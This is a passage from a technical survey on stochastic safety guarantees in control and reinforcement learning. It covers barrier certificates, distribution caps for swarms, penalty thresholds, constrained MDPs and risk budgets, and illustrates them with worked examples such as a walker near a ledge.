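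Schmid and Lygeros use linear programmes to compute the lowest and highest probabilities of staying safe for N steps. In both programmes, the constraints apply to every action. For the lowest probability, any function that meets the constraints is a lower bound on safety under every policy, so it is a certificate. For the highest, any such function is an upper bound on what the best policy can achieve, so it can prove that no policy meets a requirement, but not that one does. They show that the optimum of each programme equals the dynamic programming solution, except possibly on a set of states to which the objective gives no weight.

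When the programme is solved only approximately, it matters whether the result bounds the probability from above or below. Schmid and Lygeros tested an approximation on a robot that has to reach a corner of a 50-metre-square room without hitting a wall. They built the function from bell-shaped curves and imposed the constraints only at randomly sampled states and actions. The resulting probabilities of success tended to be higher than those from a grid. These probabilities could not serve as a safety guarantee, because even a function that met all the constraints would overestimate the best probability, and sampling leaves most constraints unchecked. The approximation was also slower, taking 5,355 seconds for 20 time steps with 400 curves, compared with 90 seconds for a grid of 10,000 points.

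### Searching for a polynomial

With continuous states, the unknown is a function, and the tests have to hold at infinitely many points. The usual approach is to look for a polynomial. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is simple enough to solve by hand. The state is a number, and each step adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The safe set runs from −1 to 1, the process starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and the horizon is 20 steps.

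Let h(x) = x². The average of (x + w)² is x² + 0.01, so h grows by an average of c = 0.01 per step. Starting from x = 0.1, the probability of leaving the safe set within 20 steps is therefore at most 0.1² + 20 × 0.01 = 0.21.

For harder systems, a computer has to choose the coefficients. Checking whether a general polynomial is non-negative everywhere is very hard, so researchers impose the stronger condition that it be a sum of squares of other polynomials. Such a sum cannot be negative. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Searching for such a matrix is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

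Most of the tests only have to hold in part of the state space. To prove that p is non-negative where s(x) ≥ 0, it is enough to find a sum of squares ξ for which p − ξs is also a sum of squares, because then p ≥ ξs ≥ 0 throughout that region. The programme optimises the coefficients of h, the multipliers ξ and the constant c together to minimise the resulting bound over all starting states. The dynamics must be polynomial and the moments of the noise must be known, since the average of h after one step depends on the averages of w, w², w³ and so on.

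This approach avoids the grid. A polynomial of degree 6 in six temperatures has 924 coefficients, whereas the grid for six rooms in an earlier section had a trillion points. In discrete time, however, the programme also has to handle h applied to the next state, which multiplies the degree of h by the degree of the dynamics. Cubic dynamics raise the degree from 6 to 18, and a polynomial of degree 18 in six variables can have 134,596 coefficients. Steinhardt and Tedrake expected this to make high-degree polynomials impractical in discrete time, which was another reason they chose exponentials. They report solving a ten-dimensional problem similar to one on which a grid-based method reached its limit at between five and eight dimensions.

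### Using a certificate to choose actions

A certificate can also guide the controller while the system is running. In each state, the controller can use the third test to find the actions that keep the average rise within c. Any policy that takes only these actions has a failure probability of at most h(x₀) + cN, whatever its other objectives. Control theorists call a function used this way a stochastic control barrier function.

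With the scores from the table and c = 0, the walker may return from the slope but may not push on, because pushing on would raise the score from 0.06 to 0.55. On flat ground, the walker may only stay, because "go" would raise the score from 0 to 0.06. Setting c = 0.06 at every step would permit "go", but the bound would grow by 6 percentage points per step. A designer can instead let c vary with time, as Steinhardt and Tedrake do, and allow a rise of 0.06 at one chosen step. The walker can then visit the slope once, and the total risk from flat ground is at most 6 percent.

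In continuous time, the condition is often easy to enforce. If the control u enters the drift as f(x) + b(x)u and does not affect the noise, the average rate of change of h is linear in u, so at each moment the controller can solve a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the one it would otherwise take. In discrete time, h is evaluated at the next state, and the condition is usually not linear in u. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) note in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* that this makes controllers harder to design.

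Suppose the controller can add a push u to the state in the example with normal noise. With h(x) = x² and c = 0.01, the condition becomes:

2xu + u² ≤ 0

This permits any push that, without the noise, would leave the state no further from the centre. If c were smaller than 0.01, a controller that relied on this rule would have no permitted action at x = 0, the safest state, because the noise alone raises the average of h by 0.01.

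All this assumes the designer already has a suitable h. When both h and the policy are unknown, their coefficients multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. A common remedy is to alternate between improving h with the policy fixed and improving the policy with h fixed. This can stop at a poor solution, but any certificate it produces along the way is valid.

### Loose bounds and missing certificates

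The converse theorem allows any function, but a computer searches only a limited class. In the ledge example, suppose we consider only functions that give the slope and the ledge the same score, a. The test on the ledge with c = 0 is then a ≥ 0.5a + 0.5, so a must be at least 1. The best bound in this class is 100 percent, although the true probability of falling from the slope is about 5 percent.

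Chen and colleagues measured how loose the bounds can be for polynomials. In their main example, each step multiplies the state by −0.5 + w, where w is uniform between −1 and 1. The safe set again runs from −1 to 1, the process starts at −0.9, the horizon is 50 steps, and the polynomials have degree 6.

| Method | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.2321 |
| Best c-martingale certificate | 0.5903 |
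| Best certificate with the new conditions | 0.5891 |

Chen and colleagues use the Bellman proof to derive new conditions for a more general third test, in which the average of h after one step may be at most h(x)/α + β. In earlier work, α and β had to satisfy an extra condition that the proof needs only in unsafe states. Chen and colleagues instead check the bound directly in those states at the first and last stages, which is enough because the bound moves in only one direction between them. This change helps more when α is poorly chosen. At α = 1.01, it lowers the bound from 0.7428 to 0.5915. It made no difference in the example with added noise, where the best bound was 0.19 and a standard approximation for random walks gives a true probability of about 0.04.

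Even the best bound in the table is about 2.5 times the exact value. The exact probability of failure jumps at the edge of the safe set, from roughly 0.3 just inside to 1 just outside. A polynomial has no jumps, so it must be close to 1 at the edge, and a low-degree polynomial is still high at −0.9. Other smooth functions have the same problem. For example, |x|^5.2 passes all the tests with c = 0 and gives a bound of 0.578 for all time, slightly better than the polynomials.

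One response is to relax the tests so that simpler functions can pass. *Reachability Verification for Stochastic Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes k-inductive certificates, whose average may rise at some steps. Another response is to use polynomials of higher degree. Chen and colleagues did this to bound the probability of reaching the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 before leaving the safe set. The exact probability within 50 steps is 0.7708, and their lower bound rose from 0.2027 with degree 2 to 0.6080 with degree 14.

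A function v that never exceeds its average after one step is not enough to prove a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target. A walker who always stays on flat ground never reaches the ledge, yet setting v to 1 on flat ground and on the ledge meets this condition and would give a probability of one. Xue (2024) gives two ways to prevent this error. One is to assume that the process must eventually reach the target or leave the safe set. The other is to discount the average by a factor slightly below one, so that waiting forever adds nothing to the bound. The second method gives a certificate for any threshold strictly below the true probability.

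*Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) gives conditions under which polynomials are enough for this problem with no time limit. The true probability must exceed the required threshold by some margin from every starting state. The noise must also spread out the next state, so that wherever the process is now, a region of very small volume has a very small probability of containing the next state. Together with some conditions on the sets and the dynamics, these conditions guarantee that a continuous certificate exists and that a polynomial can approximate it closely enough to pass the same tests. If the dynamics are polynomial, a sum-of-squares search will then succeed at some finite degree. The theorem gives no upper limit on that degree, so the programme may still be too large to solve.

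## Does limiting the chance of each state at each moment make a trajectory safe?

The certificates in the previous section bound the probability that a trajectory ever leaves the safe set. Another line of research limits the probability of each state at each moment, which is the per-moment bound from the first section. Like the overheating machine in that section, a process can meet these limits and still be likely to fail at some point, and in some cases failure is certain.

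Suppose a process moves around a ring of 20 states, one state per step, and is equally likely to start in any of them. One of the states is forbidden. The process is in the forbidden state with probability 0.05 at every moment, so it always meets a per-moment bound of 0.05, but every trajectory visits the forbidden state within 20 steps.

Two other processes on the same 20 states, with the same random start, give different results:

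| Process | Chance of being in the forbidden state at any one moment | Chance of visiting it in the first 20 moments |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jumps to a random state at each step | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Moves around the ring | 0.05 | 1 |

All three processes have the same distribution over states at every moment, so no limit on that distribution can distinguish the harmless process from the one that always fails. The ring is the worst case that Boole's inequality allows, since 20 × 0.05 = 1.

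Per-moment limits are still useful in two situations. If failure is permanent, as in the ledge example, the per-moment and joint bounds agree. And in a large swarm of vehicles, the main concern may be the share of vehicles in each place at each moment, whatever route any one of them took.

### From forbidden states to limits on probability

In a deterministic system, a designer can specify safety as a list with a 0 for each forbidden state and a 1 for each permitted one. In *Controlled Markov chains with safety upper bound*, Arapostathis, Kumar and Tangirala (2003) let each entry be any number from 0 to 1, which caps the probability of being in that state at each moment. They ask which policies keep every safe starting distribution safe, and which starting distributions stay safe under a given policy.

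*State-feedback control of Markov chains with safety bounds* (2003) adds lower limits and covers processes that move in cycles or split into separate groups of states. *On optimal control of Markov chains with safety constraint* (Hsu, Arapostathis and Kumar, 2006) allows any set of linear limits and uses a linear programme to find a stationary policy that is safe and has the best long-run average performance. More recent work includes *Controlled Markov Processes With Safety State Constraints* (El Chamie, Yu and colleagues, 2019) and *Safety Constraints In Control Systems* (Janak, 2025), a dissertation that applies the idea to swarms.

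In the mathematics of this section, xₜ is the list of probabilities of all the states at time t, rather than a single state. If q(u | j) is the probability that the policy picks action u in state j, then:

xₜ₊₁ = M xₜ, where Mᵢⱼ = Σᵤ P(i | j, u) q(u | j)

The state moves at random, but its distribution does not. Once we know the starting distribution and the policy, we can calculate every later distribution exactly. M also depends linearly on the policy, which makes many of the problems below solvable by linear programming. The safety requirement is:

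B xₜ ≤ d at every time t

Each row of B, together with the matching entry of d, expresses one limit. If each state's probability has its own cap, B is the identity matrix and d lists the caps. A row can also limit the total probability of several states, or set a minimum.

*Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) limits the discounted sum Σₜ γᵗ P(state s at time t), where γ is a discount factor below one. This is closer to the cost budgets in the next section, and it doesn't set a separate limit for each moment.

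### One policy for every safe distribution

If the initial distribution of a swarm's vehicles is unknown, the control policy must turn every safe distribution into another safe one. Linear-programming duality reduces this requirement, which covers infinitely many distributions, to a finite list of inequalities.

Take one limit, number i, and let c be row i of BM. The limit holds at the next step if cᵀx ≤ dᵢ for every safe x. Now suppose we find a list of non-negative numbers y, one for each limit, and a number z of either sign, such that:

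c ≤ Bᵀy + z𝟏

Here 𝟏 is a column of ones. The entries of any safe x are non-negative and add up to one, so:

cᵀx ≤ yᵀBx + z ≤ yᵀd + z

If yᵀd + z is at most dᵢ, the limit holds for every safe x. Duality adds that, as long as at least one safe distribution exists, the smallest possible value of yᵀd + z equals the largest value of cᵀx. So whenever the limit really does hold for all safe distributions, some y and z prove it. Stacking the lists y as the rows of a matrix Y, and the numbers z as a column, gives one condition for all the limits:

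BM ≤ YB + z𝟏ᵀ, Yd + z ≤ d, Y ≥ 0

B and d are fixed and M is linear in the policy, so these inequalities are jointly linear in the policy, Y and z. A single linear programme can therefore find a suitable policy or show that none exists. Checking every corner of the safe region would also work for a given policy, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states.

For example, suppose a swarm moves between a depot, a field and a dock, and the share of the swarm at each is capped at 0.5, 1 and 0.1 respectively. Under some policy, the chance that a vehicle is at the dock at the next step is 0.06 from the depot, 0.04 from the field and 0.5 from the dock. In the worst safe distribution, the places with the highest chances are filled to their caps first, so 0.1 of the swarm is at the dock, 0.5 at the depot and the remaining 0.4 in the field. The share at the dock one step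 later is then 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.016 = 0.096, which is within the dock's cap of 0.1.

In the dual proof of the same bound, z is 0.04, the chance from the field, and y is how far each of the other chances exceeds z, which is 0.02 for the depot and 0.46 for the dock. The bound is again 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.096.

### Which starting distributions stay safe?

Often no policy passes this test. In the ledge example, suppose the only limit is that the probability of "fallen" can't exceed ε, where ε is less than one. If that probability is already ε and there is any chance that the walker is on the ledge, it will exceed ε at the next step under every policy. The designer then has to find a smaller set of starting distributions.

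For a fixed policy, the method resembles the removal algorithm for the viability kernel, but it removes distributions instead of states:

S₀ = {x : Bx ≤ d}

Sₖ₊₁ = {x in Sₖ : Mx in Sₖ}

The distributions that remain after every round form the maximal invariant set, which contains exactly the starting distributions that stay safe forever under that policy. The algorithm can stop if a round removes nothing. We can check for this by applying the duality condition to the limits that define Sₖ.

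Under the cautious policy in the ledge example, the maximal invariant set consists of the distributions for which:

x(fallen) + (10/19) x(ledge) + (1/19) x(slope) ≤ ε

Each weight is the exact probability of ever falling after starting in that state. The rounds approach these weights but never reach them, so the algorithm runs forever. Janak avoids this problem by first calculating the distribution, or the cycle of distributions, that the process approaches from each starting point. The improved algorithm begins with the safe distributions whose long-run behaviour is also safe. In the ledge example, this initial set is already the answer. Janak gives a four-state process with the same pattern, where the ordinary algorithm never stops and the improved one finishes immediately.

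The ordinary algorithm does stop if every start leads to the same long-run distribution and that distribution meets all the limits by some margin. After a fixed number of steps, every distribution is then close enough to the long-run one to meet them too, so later steps need no checking. Hsu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of rounds under an assumption of this kind, and show that a process with two states needs at most one round.

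Janak applies the theory to a swarm on a grid of 13 by 7 cells, in which no cell may hold more than 3.6 percent of the vehicles. The vehicles wander at random until they reach cells that spell out the letters A, C and L, and eventually spread evenly over those letters. Each cell then holds at most 1/28 of the swarm, or about 3.57 percent, just under the cap. For starting distributions that lead to this even spread, checking the cap for the first 206 steps is enough to prove that it holds forever.

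### Policies that change over time

Allowing the policy to change over time can enlarge the set of safe starting distributions. Suppose a fleet of patrol boats must always have between 20 and 24 percent of its boats in the harbour. At each step, every boat at the base goes to either the harbour or the coast, and every boat that is out returns to base.

Suppose 60 percent of the boats start at the base, 20 percent in the harbour and 20 percent on the coast. The share leaving the base then alternates between 60 and 40 percent of the fleet. At most 40 percent of the departing boats may go to the harbour when 60 percent of the fleet leaves, and at least 50 percent must go there when 40 percent leaves. No fixed policy meets both conditions, but a policy that alternates between sending 40 and 50 percent to the harbour does.

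With fixed policies, only fleets with 45.5 to 54.5 percent of their boats at the base can stay within the limits. With policies that change over time, the range is 20 to 80 percent.

*On non-stationary policies and maximal invariant safe sets of controlled Markov chains* (Wu, Arapostathis and Kumar, 2004) shows that the time-dependent policies needed for safety can be derived from stationary policies of an augmented process. In the patrol example, adding a marker for odd and even steps is enough. The paper also gives an algorithm for computing the largest set of safe starting distributions.

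The rounds from the previous subsection extend to policies that change over time. A distribution x survives a round if there are non-negative numbers f(j, u), the probabilities of being in state j and taking action u, that meet two conditions:

- For each state j, the sum of f(j, u) over the actions equals x(j).
- The next distribution, Σⱼ,ᵤ P(i | j, u) f(j, u), lies in the set left after the previous round.

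Both conditions are linear, so each round still produces a set with flat sides, although calculating those sides can take a lot of computation. Janak instead uses sums of squares to approximate the set from outside. Any start outside the approximation is unsafe, but a start inside it may also be unsafe, because the approximation can be larger than the set.

In one of Janak's examples, the vehicles move around three places in a ring, and each place must hold at least 10 percent of the swarm. Under the original fixed policy, a swarm split 10, 10 and 80 percent breaks the limit at the next step, when the second place holds 9.5 percent. The swarm can keep this split indefinitely if vehicles instead move on with probability 0.8 from each of the first two places and 0.1 from the third. The policy printed in the dissertation does not keep the split, because it would send most of the swarm to the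 first place.

### Why backward induction fails

Dynamic programming normally works backwards in time and picks the best action in each state separately. A cap on the distribution makes these choices depend on each other. Suppose a swarm of vehicles is split evenly between two sites, both next to a charging station that can hold half the swarm, and each vehicle that reaches the station earns a reward. If the action at each site is chosen separately, the best choice is to send every vehicle to the station, but then the whole swarm arrives, which is twice what the station can hold. How many vehicles should leave one site therefore depends on how many leave the other and on how many are at each site.

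Randomising also helps here, although it cannot raise the maximum probability of keeping a single trajectory safe. If all the vehicles are in one place and follow the same deterministic rule, they all choose the same action, but a random choice splits them up.

El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, restore dynamic programming in principle by treating the whole distribution as the state. Let Jₜ(x) be the highest expected reward from time t onwards, and rₜ(q) the list of expected rewards in each state under the rule q:

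Jₜ(x) = max over permitted q of [xᵀrₜ(q) + Jₜ₊₁(M(q)x)]

Without caps, Jₜ(x) is the average of the ordinary state values, weighted by x. The maximisation then splits into a separate problem for each state, which gives the usual recursion. Caps prevent this split, and Jₜ is then a function defined over infinitely many distributions, with no simple formula.

More generally, Bellman's principle of optimality can fail under constraints. The principle says that the rest of an optimal policy is itself optimal from whatever state the process has reached. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) cites a counterexample by Moshe Haviv for processes that can settle into separate groups of states. One proposed repair changes the constraint as the process visits new states. The 2023 paper argues that this is unsatisfactory for safety, because a safety guarantee should not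 change while the process runs.

If the starting distribution is known and the horizon is finite, the problem becomes much easier. Janak uses the state–action probabilities fₜ(j, u) as the unknowns at each time. The reward, transitions and caps are all linear in these probabilities, so a linear programme finds the best policy exactly. The policy picks action u in state j with probability fₜ(j, u) / xₜ(j), but this policy may break the caps if the swarm starts from a different distribution.

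### A policy for an unknown start

The algorithm of El Chamie and Açıkmeşe gives up some reward so that the policy works from every safe start. It only considers rules that keep every safe distribution safe, which the duality condition describes with linear inequalities. Call this set of rules C. The algorithm begins with U_N, the list of final rewards, and works backwards. At each step, it chooses the rule qₜ in C that gives the best result for the worst safe distribution:

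qₜ maximises, over q in C, the minimum over safe x of xᵀ[rₜ(q) + M(q)ᵀUₜ₊₁]

Uₜ = rₜ(qₜ) + M(qₜ)ᵀUₜ₊₁

Duality turns the inner minimisation into a maximisation, which combines with the outer one into a single linear programme per step. If several rules tie for the best worst case, the algorithm chooses the one closest to the best policy without caps.

From a starting distribution x₁, the policy's expected total reward is x₁ᵀU₁. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe prove by backward induction that this is a lower bound on the best reward any policy can achieve within the caps. If Uₜ₊₁ gives a lower bound on the best future reward from every safe distribution, then so does Uₜ, because choosing a rule from C can't give more reward than choosing one to suit the actual distribution. The bound guarantees a minimum reward, but it doesn't show how much less reward the policy gets than the best safe one. If no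 rule keeps every safe distribution safe, C is empty and the algorithm cannot start.

They test the algorithm on a swarm in a grid of three by three bins. A vehicle can try to move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, but may end up somewhere else. The rewards and caps are:

| Bin | Reward per step | Largest permitted share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.05 |
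| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 0.2 |

All the vehicles start in bin 6. Bin 5 lies between them and bin 4, which has the highest reward. Without caps, the best policy sends most of the swarm straight through bin 5, where the share reaches 0.8, or 16 times the cap. After five steps the whole swarm is in bin 4, which is capped at half the swarm.

The new policy meets every cap at every step. It earns less than the policy without caps, but the caps make some of this loss unavoidable. The best permitted distribution, with 0.5 of the swarm in bin 4, 0.05 in bin 5 and the rest in bins 7 to 9, earns 6.6 per step, compared with 10 when every vehicle is in bin 4. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe report that choosing the tied rule closest to the uncapped policy brings the reward closer to the uncapped maximum. They do not compare this reward with that of the best policy that meets the caps, although the linear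 programme for a known start could calculate that policy here.

The caps apply to probabilities, so the actual share of vehicles in a bin can exceed its cap. If 100 vehicles move independently and each is in bin 5 with probability 0.05, more than five of them are there about 38 percent of the time. With 10,000 vehicles, the standard deviation of the share is only about 0.2 percentage points, so a designer can allow for it by setting the cap slightly lower. The cap then limits crowding in the bin but does not protect individual vehicles. If bin 5 could damage a vehicle, every vehicle could still pass through it eventually with a 5 percent share at every step, as on the ring of 20 states.

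## Can penalties or cost budgets replace a safety constraint?

The caps in the previous section limit where the process may be at each moment. Designers of learning systems more often allow every state and either subtract a penalty from the reward when the process fails or set a budget for the expected total of a cost. Both methods work with standard learning algorithms, but a penalty can produce only certain levels of risk, and a budget on discounted costs can permit a policy that is certain to fail if the failure comes late enough.

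### Putting a price on falling

Suppose the walker in the ledge example receives a reward of 1 for each "go" and a penalty p for falling, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. On the slope, returning is always better than pushing on, so the only decision is whether to leave flat ground.

Let D be the discounted probability that a walker on the slope falls before getting back to flat ground. The walker slips onto the ledge with probability 0.1, and from there either falls or is back on the slope:

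D = 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5D)

This gives D ≈ 0.0515. A trip starts one step earlier, so its expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.0515p, or about 0.051p. The trip is worth making if this is less than 1, or equivalently if p is below about 19.6.

A walker who gets back to flat ground faces the same choice again, so if one trip is worth making, every later trip is too. At a penalty of 19, the best policy is to keep making trips. Each trip ends in a fall with probability 1/19, so the walker eventually falls with probability one, after 19 trips on average. Raising the penalty to 20 makes it best never to leave flat ground, which reduces the lifetime risk to zero.

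Suppose the designer accepts a lifetime risk of 10 percent. No penalty makes a policy with this risk the only optimal one, because the optimal policy jumps from certain failure to no risk as the penalty rises. At the penalty where it switches, going and staying have equal value, so every way of choosing between them is optimal.

Yet suitable policies exist. The walker can make one trip and, after returning safely, make a second with probability 0.95. The risk is then 1/19 + (18/19) × 0.95 × (1/19), which is exactly 0.1. The walker can also use memory instead of a random choice, making the second trip only if the first did not cross the ledge. The risk is again exactly 0.1.

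### When a large enough penalty works

Penalties do better if the aim is zero risk. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani, Heim and colleagues, proves that under certain conditions there is a finite penalty threshold p* above which every optimal policy keeps the process in the viability kernel from any start inside it. These policies also achieve as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further changes nothing inside the kernel, because these policies never incur it there.

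The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and discounting, and that an optimal policy exists. It also requires a limit T on how long the process can last outside the kernel before it fails. In discrete time, the threshold is:

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (a − b)/γ − v] / γᵀ

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, and v is the lowest value of the best safe policy inside the kernel. The number b is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the process in the kernel, and a is the highest reward for any other action. The bracket measures the incentive to leave the kernel. Dividing by γᵀ offsets the discounting of a penalty that may arrive T steps later. With γ = 0.9 and T = 100, this division multiplies the bracket by about 38,000.

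The paper's example of a robot on a shelf shows the same effect in continuous time. The robot loses reward while driving along the shelf and gains it while falling. With the paper's settings, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 295 if it takes five. A designer should therefore apply the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, rather than at the crash.

The penalty needed also depends on the reward. In one example, a satellite has to stay within a range of distances from a planet. If the only reward is 1 for reaching equilibrium, any positive penalty works. If the satellite instead gets 1 whenever it is near the equilibrium position, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be at least 111, because the satellite is then also rewarded for passing through at a speed that leads to failure.

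The ledge example involves chance, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a similar result holds for any finite model with discounting. Such a model has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so for a given state in the kernel there is a δ > 0 such that each policy either never fails from that state or has a discounted failure probability of at least δ. Since total rewards are bounded, a large enough penalty makes every policy that can fail worse than a safe one.

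However, the threshold can be enormous. If "return" slipped onto the ledge once in a million attempts, the threshold would rise from 19.6 to about 2 million. Penalties this large can cause numerical problems and poor exploration. The theorem also concerns exact value functions, and the paper leaves open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates them.

If the kernel is empty, no policy is safe, whatever the penalty. The penalty then sets a trade-off between reward and risk, and the designer can find out what that trade-off is only by computing or measuring the resulting failure probability.

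### Budgets and occupation measures

A constrained MDP lets the designer directly set a budget d on the expected total of a cost c. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference.

With discounting, a linear programme finds the best policy within the budget. Its unknowns form the occupation measure, which records how often the process takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

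f(x, u) = Σₜ γᵗ P(xₜ = x, uₜ = u)

If μ is the starting distribution and r the reward, the programme is:

maximise Σ r(x, u) f(x, u)

subject to Σᵤ f(y, u) = μ(y) + γ Σₓ,ᵤ P(y | x, u) f(x, u) for every state y,

Σ c(x, u) f(x, u) ≤ d, and f ≥ 0

The equations ensure that some policy could produce these visits, and we can read that policy off f as in the previous section. A model with n states has n equations and one budget, so a corner solution has at most n + 1 positive entries. If the process visits every state, each state has at least one positive entry. That leaves at most one extra, so the policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

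Another way to handle the budget is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary MDP with a penalty. An algorithm can raise λ when the policy exceeds the budget and lower λ when the policy is under it. By duality, for a suitable λ, the best policy within the budget is also optimal for the penalised problem.

But the penalised problem may also have other optimal policies, including some that exceed the budget. In an example from *Safe Value Functions*, the budget on discounted risk is 0.01, and the best policy within that budget is optimal for the penalised problem only when the penalty is 10. At that penalty, every policy is optimal, including one that always fails.

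One remedy is to find the best policies just below and just above the switching point and choose between them at random at the start. In the ledge example, the walker would keep going out forever with probability 0.1 and otherwise never leave flat ground. This meets the 10 percent limit and gives 1.9 trips on average, exactly as many as the policy with one or two trips. However, it also makes a fall certain for one walker in ten as soon as the choice is made.

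### Why discounting hides late failures

As the first section showed, if the first failure incurs a cost of 1, the expected undiscounted total cost equals the failure probability. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, calculate this probability using occupation measures. They multiply the expected number of visits to each safe state by the chance of failing on the next step, then sum over the safe states. A cautious walker who starts on the slope visits the ledge 0.105 times on average and has a 0.5 chance of falling on each visit, so the failure probability is about 0.053, as before.

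Discounting breaks this equality, because a failure at time τ counts for only γ^τ. At γ = 0.99, a failure certain to happen at step 500 counts for only 0.0066, which is within a budget of 0.01.

The linear programme can produce such a policy. With γ = 0.99 and a discounted budget of 0.1, the solution for a walker starting on flat ground is to go with probability 0.022 at each step on the flat and always return from the slope. This walker falls with probability one, after about 870 steps on average.

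Suppose a walker makes one trip straight away, a second immediately after it if they survive, and then a third with probability 0.038. This policy earns the same discounted reward at the same discounted cost, but its lifetime risk is only 10.4 percent. The programme rates the two policies equally because it counts only the discounted totals.

A discounted budget can still give a guarantee over a fixed horizon. Any failure within N steps adds at least γᴺ to the discounted total, so the probability of failing by then is at most that total divided by γᴺ. To keep the risk over 500 steps below 10 percent at γ = 0.99, the designer would need a budget of about 0.00066. A budget this small can rule out many acceptable policies, because the bound treats every failure as if it happened at step N.

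Without discounting, the linear programme requires the expected number of visits to be finite, which a time limit ensures. The ledge example also shows that a stationary policy may not be enough when there is no time limit. Under such a policy, the walker has the same chance of going each time. If that chance is above zero, the trips never stop and the lifetime risk is one; otherwise the risk is zero. A lifetime risk of 10 percent therefore requires a policy that uses some information about the past.

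### Why the history matters

The previous section mentioned Moshe Haviv's counterexample to Bellman's principle of optimality, which *On Bellman’s principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* restates in terms of safety. A process starts in state i, and the total risk may be at most 0.125. With probability 0.5, it enters a branch with a failure risk of 0.2. Otherwise, it reaches state j, where the controller has two options:

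| Action in j | Risk of failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 20 |
| b | 0.1 | 10 |

If the process starts in j, both actions are within the limit, and b has the lower cost. If it starts in i, choosing b gives a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is too high, so the controller has to choose a, which gives exactly 0.125. The best action in j therefore depends on whether the process started there or arrived from i, although its future behaviour is the same in both cases.

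This is because the branch the process avoided already uses 0.1 of the risk budget. That leaves 0.025 for the half of trajectories that reach j, or a risk of 0.05 for each of them, and action a is the best choice within that limit. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) argues along these lines that the principle still holds if we let the rest of the policy be optimal for a different problem from the one we would pose if the process started in j.

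### Adding the remaining risk to the state

If the state includes the remaining risk, dynamic programming works again. Let V(x, r) be the highest expected reward from state x when the probability of failure from now on may be at most r. The controller chooses an action u and assigns a new limit r(y) to each possible next state y:

V(x, r) = max over u and r(·) of [r̄(x, u) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, u) V(y, r(y))]

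subject to Σ_y P(y | x, u) r(y) ≤ r

Here r̄ is the reward. For a failed state, r(y) must equal 1, and for any other state it must be at least the state's lowest achievable failure probability. The controller may also toss a coin first and divide the limit between the outcomes.

For the walker with a lifetime limit of 0.1, a first trip leaves a limit of 0.05 after a safe return. Another trip carries a risk of 1/19, so the walker can take it with probability 0.95, which gives the policy found earlier. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) also uses a "risk-to-go" and obtains a consistent policy for Haviv's example. This approach adds a continuous variable and requires choosing limits for all the next states at every step.

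### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sometimes the limit applies to the cost of each single trajectory, as with damage that must never exceed 5. The state then needs only the unspent part of the budget, which the controller can track by subtraction. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use this idea for reinforcement learning. If z is the remaining budget and l the safety cost, then:

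zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(xₜ, uₜ)) / γ_l, with z₀ = d

The discount factor for safety costs, γ_l, is 1 in the paper's experiments. Once z is negative, a large constant n replaces the usual cost at every step. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP with a Bellman equation, so any standard learning algorithm applies. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost would stay within the budget with probability one.

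The remaining budget does not measure the remaining risk. If the only safety cost is 1 for falling, a walker who is still standing has used none of the budget, however many dangerous trips came before. A single fall would exceed any budget below 1, so with such a budget the method allows no risk of falling and cannot express a 10 percent limit on that risk.

Sootla and colleagues compared their method with a Lagrangian method and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the constraint into each policy update. In a task where the learner balances a double pendulum, the Lagrangian method and CPO both met the budget on average, but the costs of individual trajectories varied widely even though the pendulum's dynamics are deterministic. Both methods kept the safety cost low for some starting positions and exceeded the budget for others to do the task better.

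When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state, the learner became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories that overspent, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

The guarantee of probability one applies only to the exact solution with infinite n. The paper describes its learned pendulum policies as safe with probability one because no test trajectory exceeded the budget. Each policy was tested on 100 trajectories, with five training runs per method, but even 500 trajectories without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of about 0.6 percent. In a harder navigation task with dozens of state variables, a few trajectories did exceed the budget. The method also does not prevent violations during training, a problem covered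 in the section on safe exploration.

### Controllers that give up on purpose

A joint chance constraint can have the unwanted effect of making a cost-minimising controller choose an action that is certain to fail, because doing so lowers the expected cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (June 2026), by Schmid, Miller and colleagues, gives a one-step example with two actions. One has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 0.25, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action with probability 0.5.

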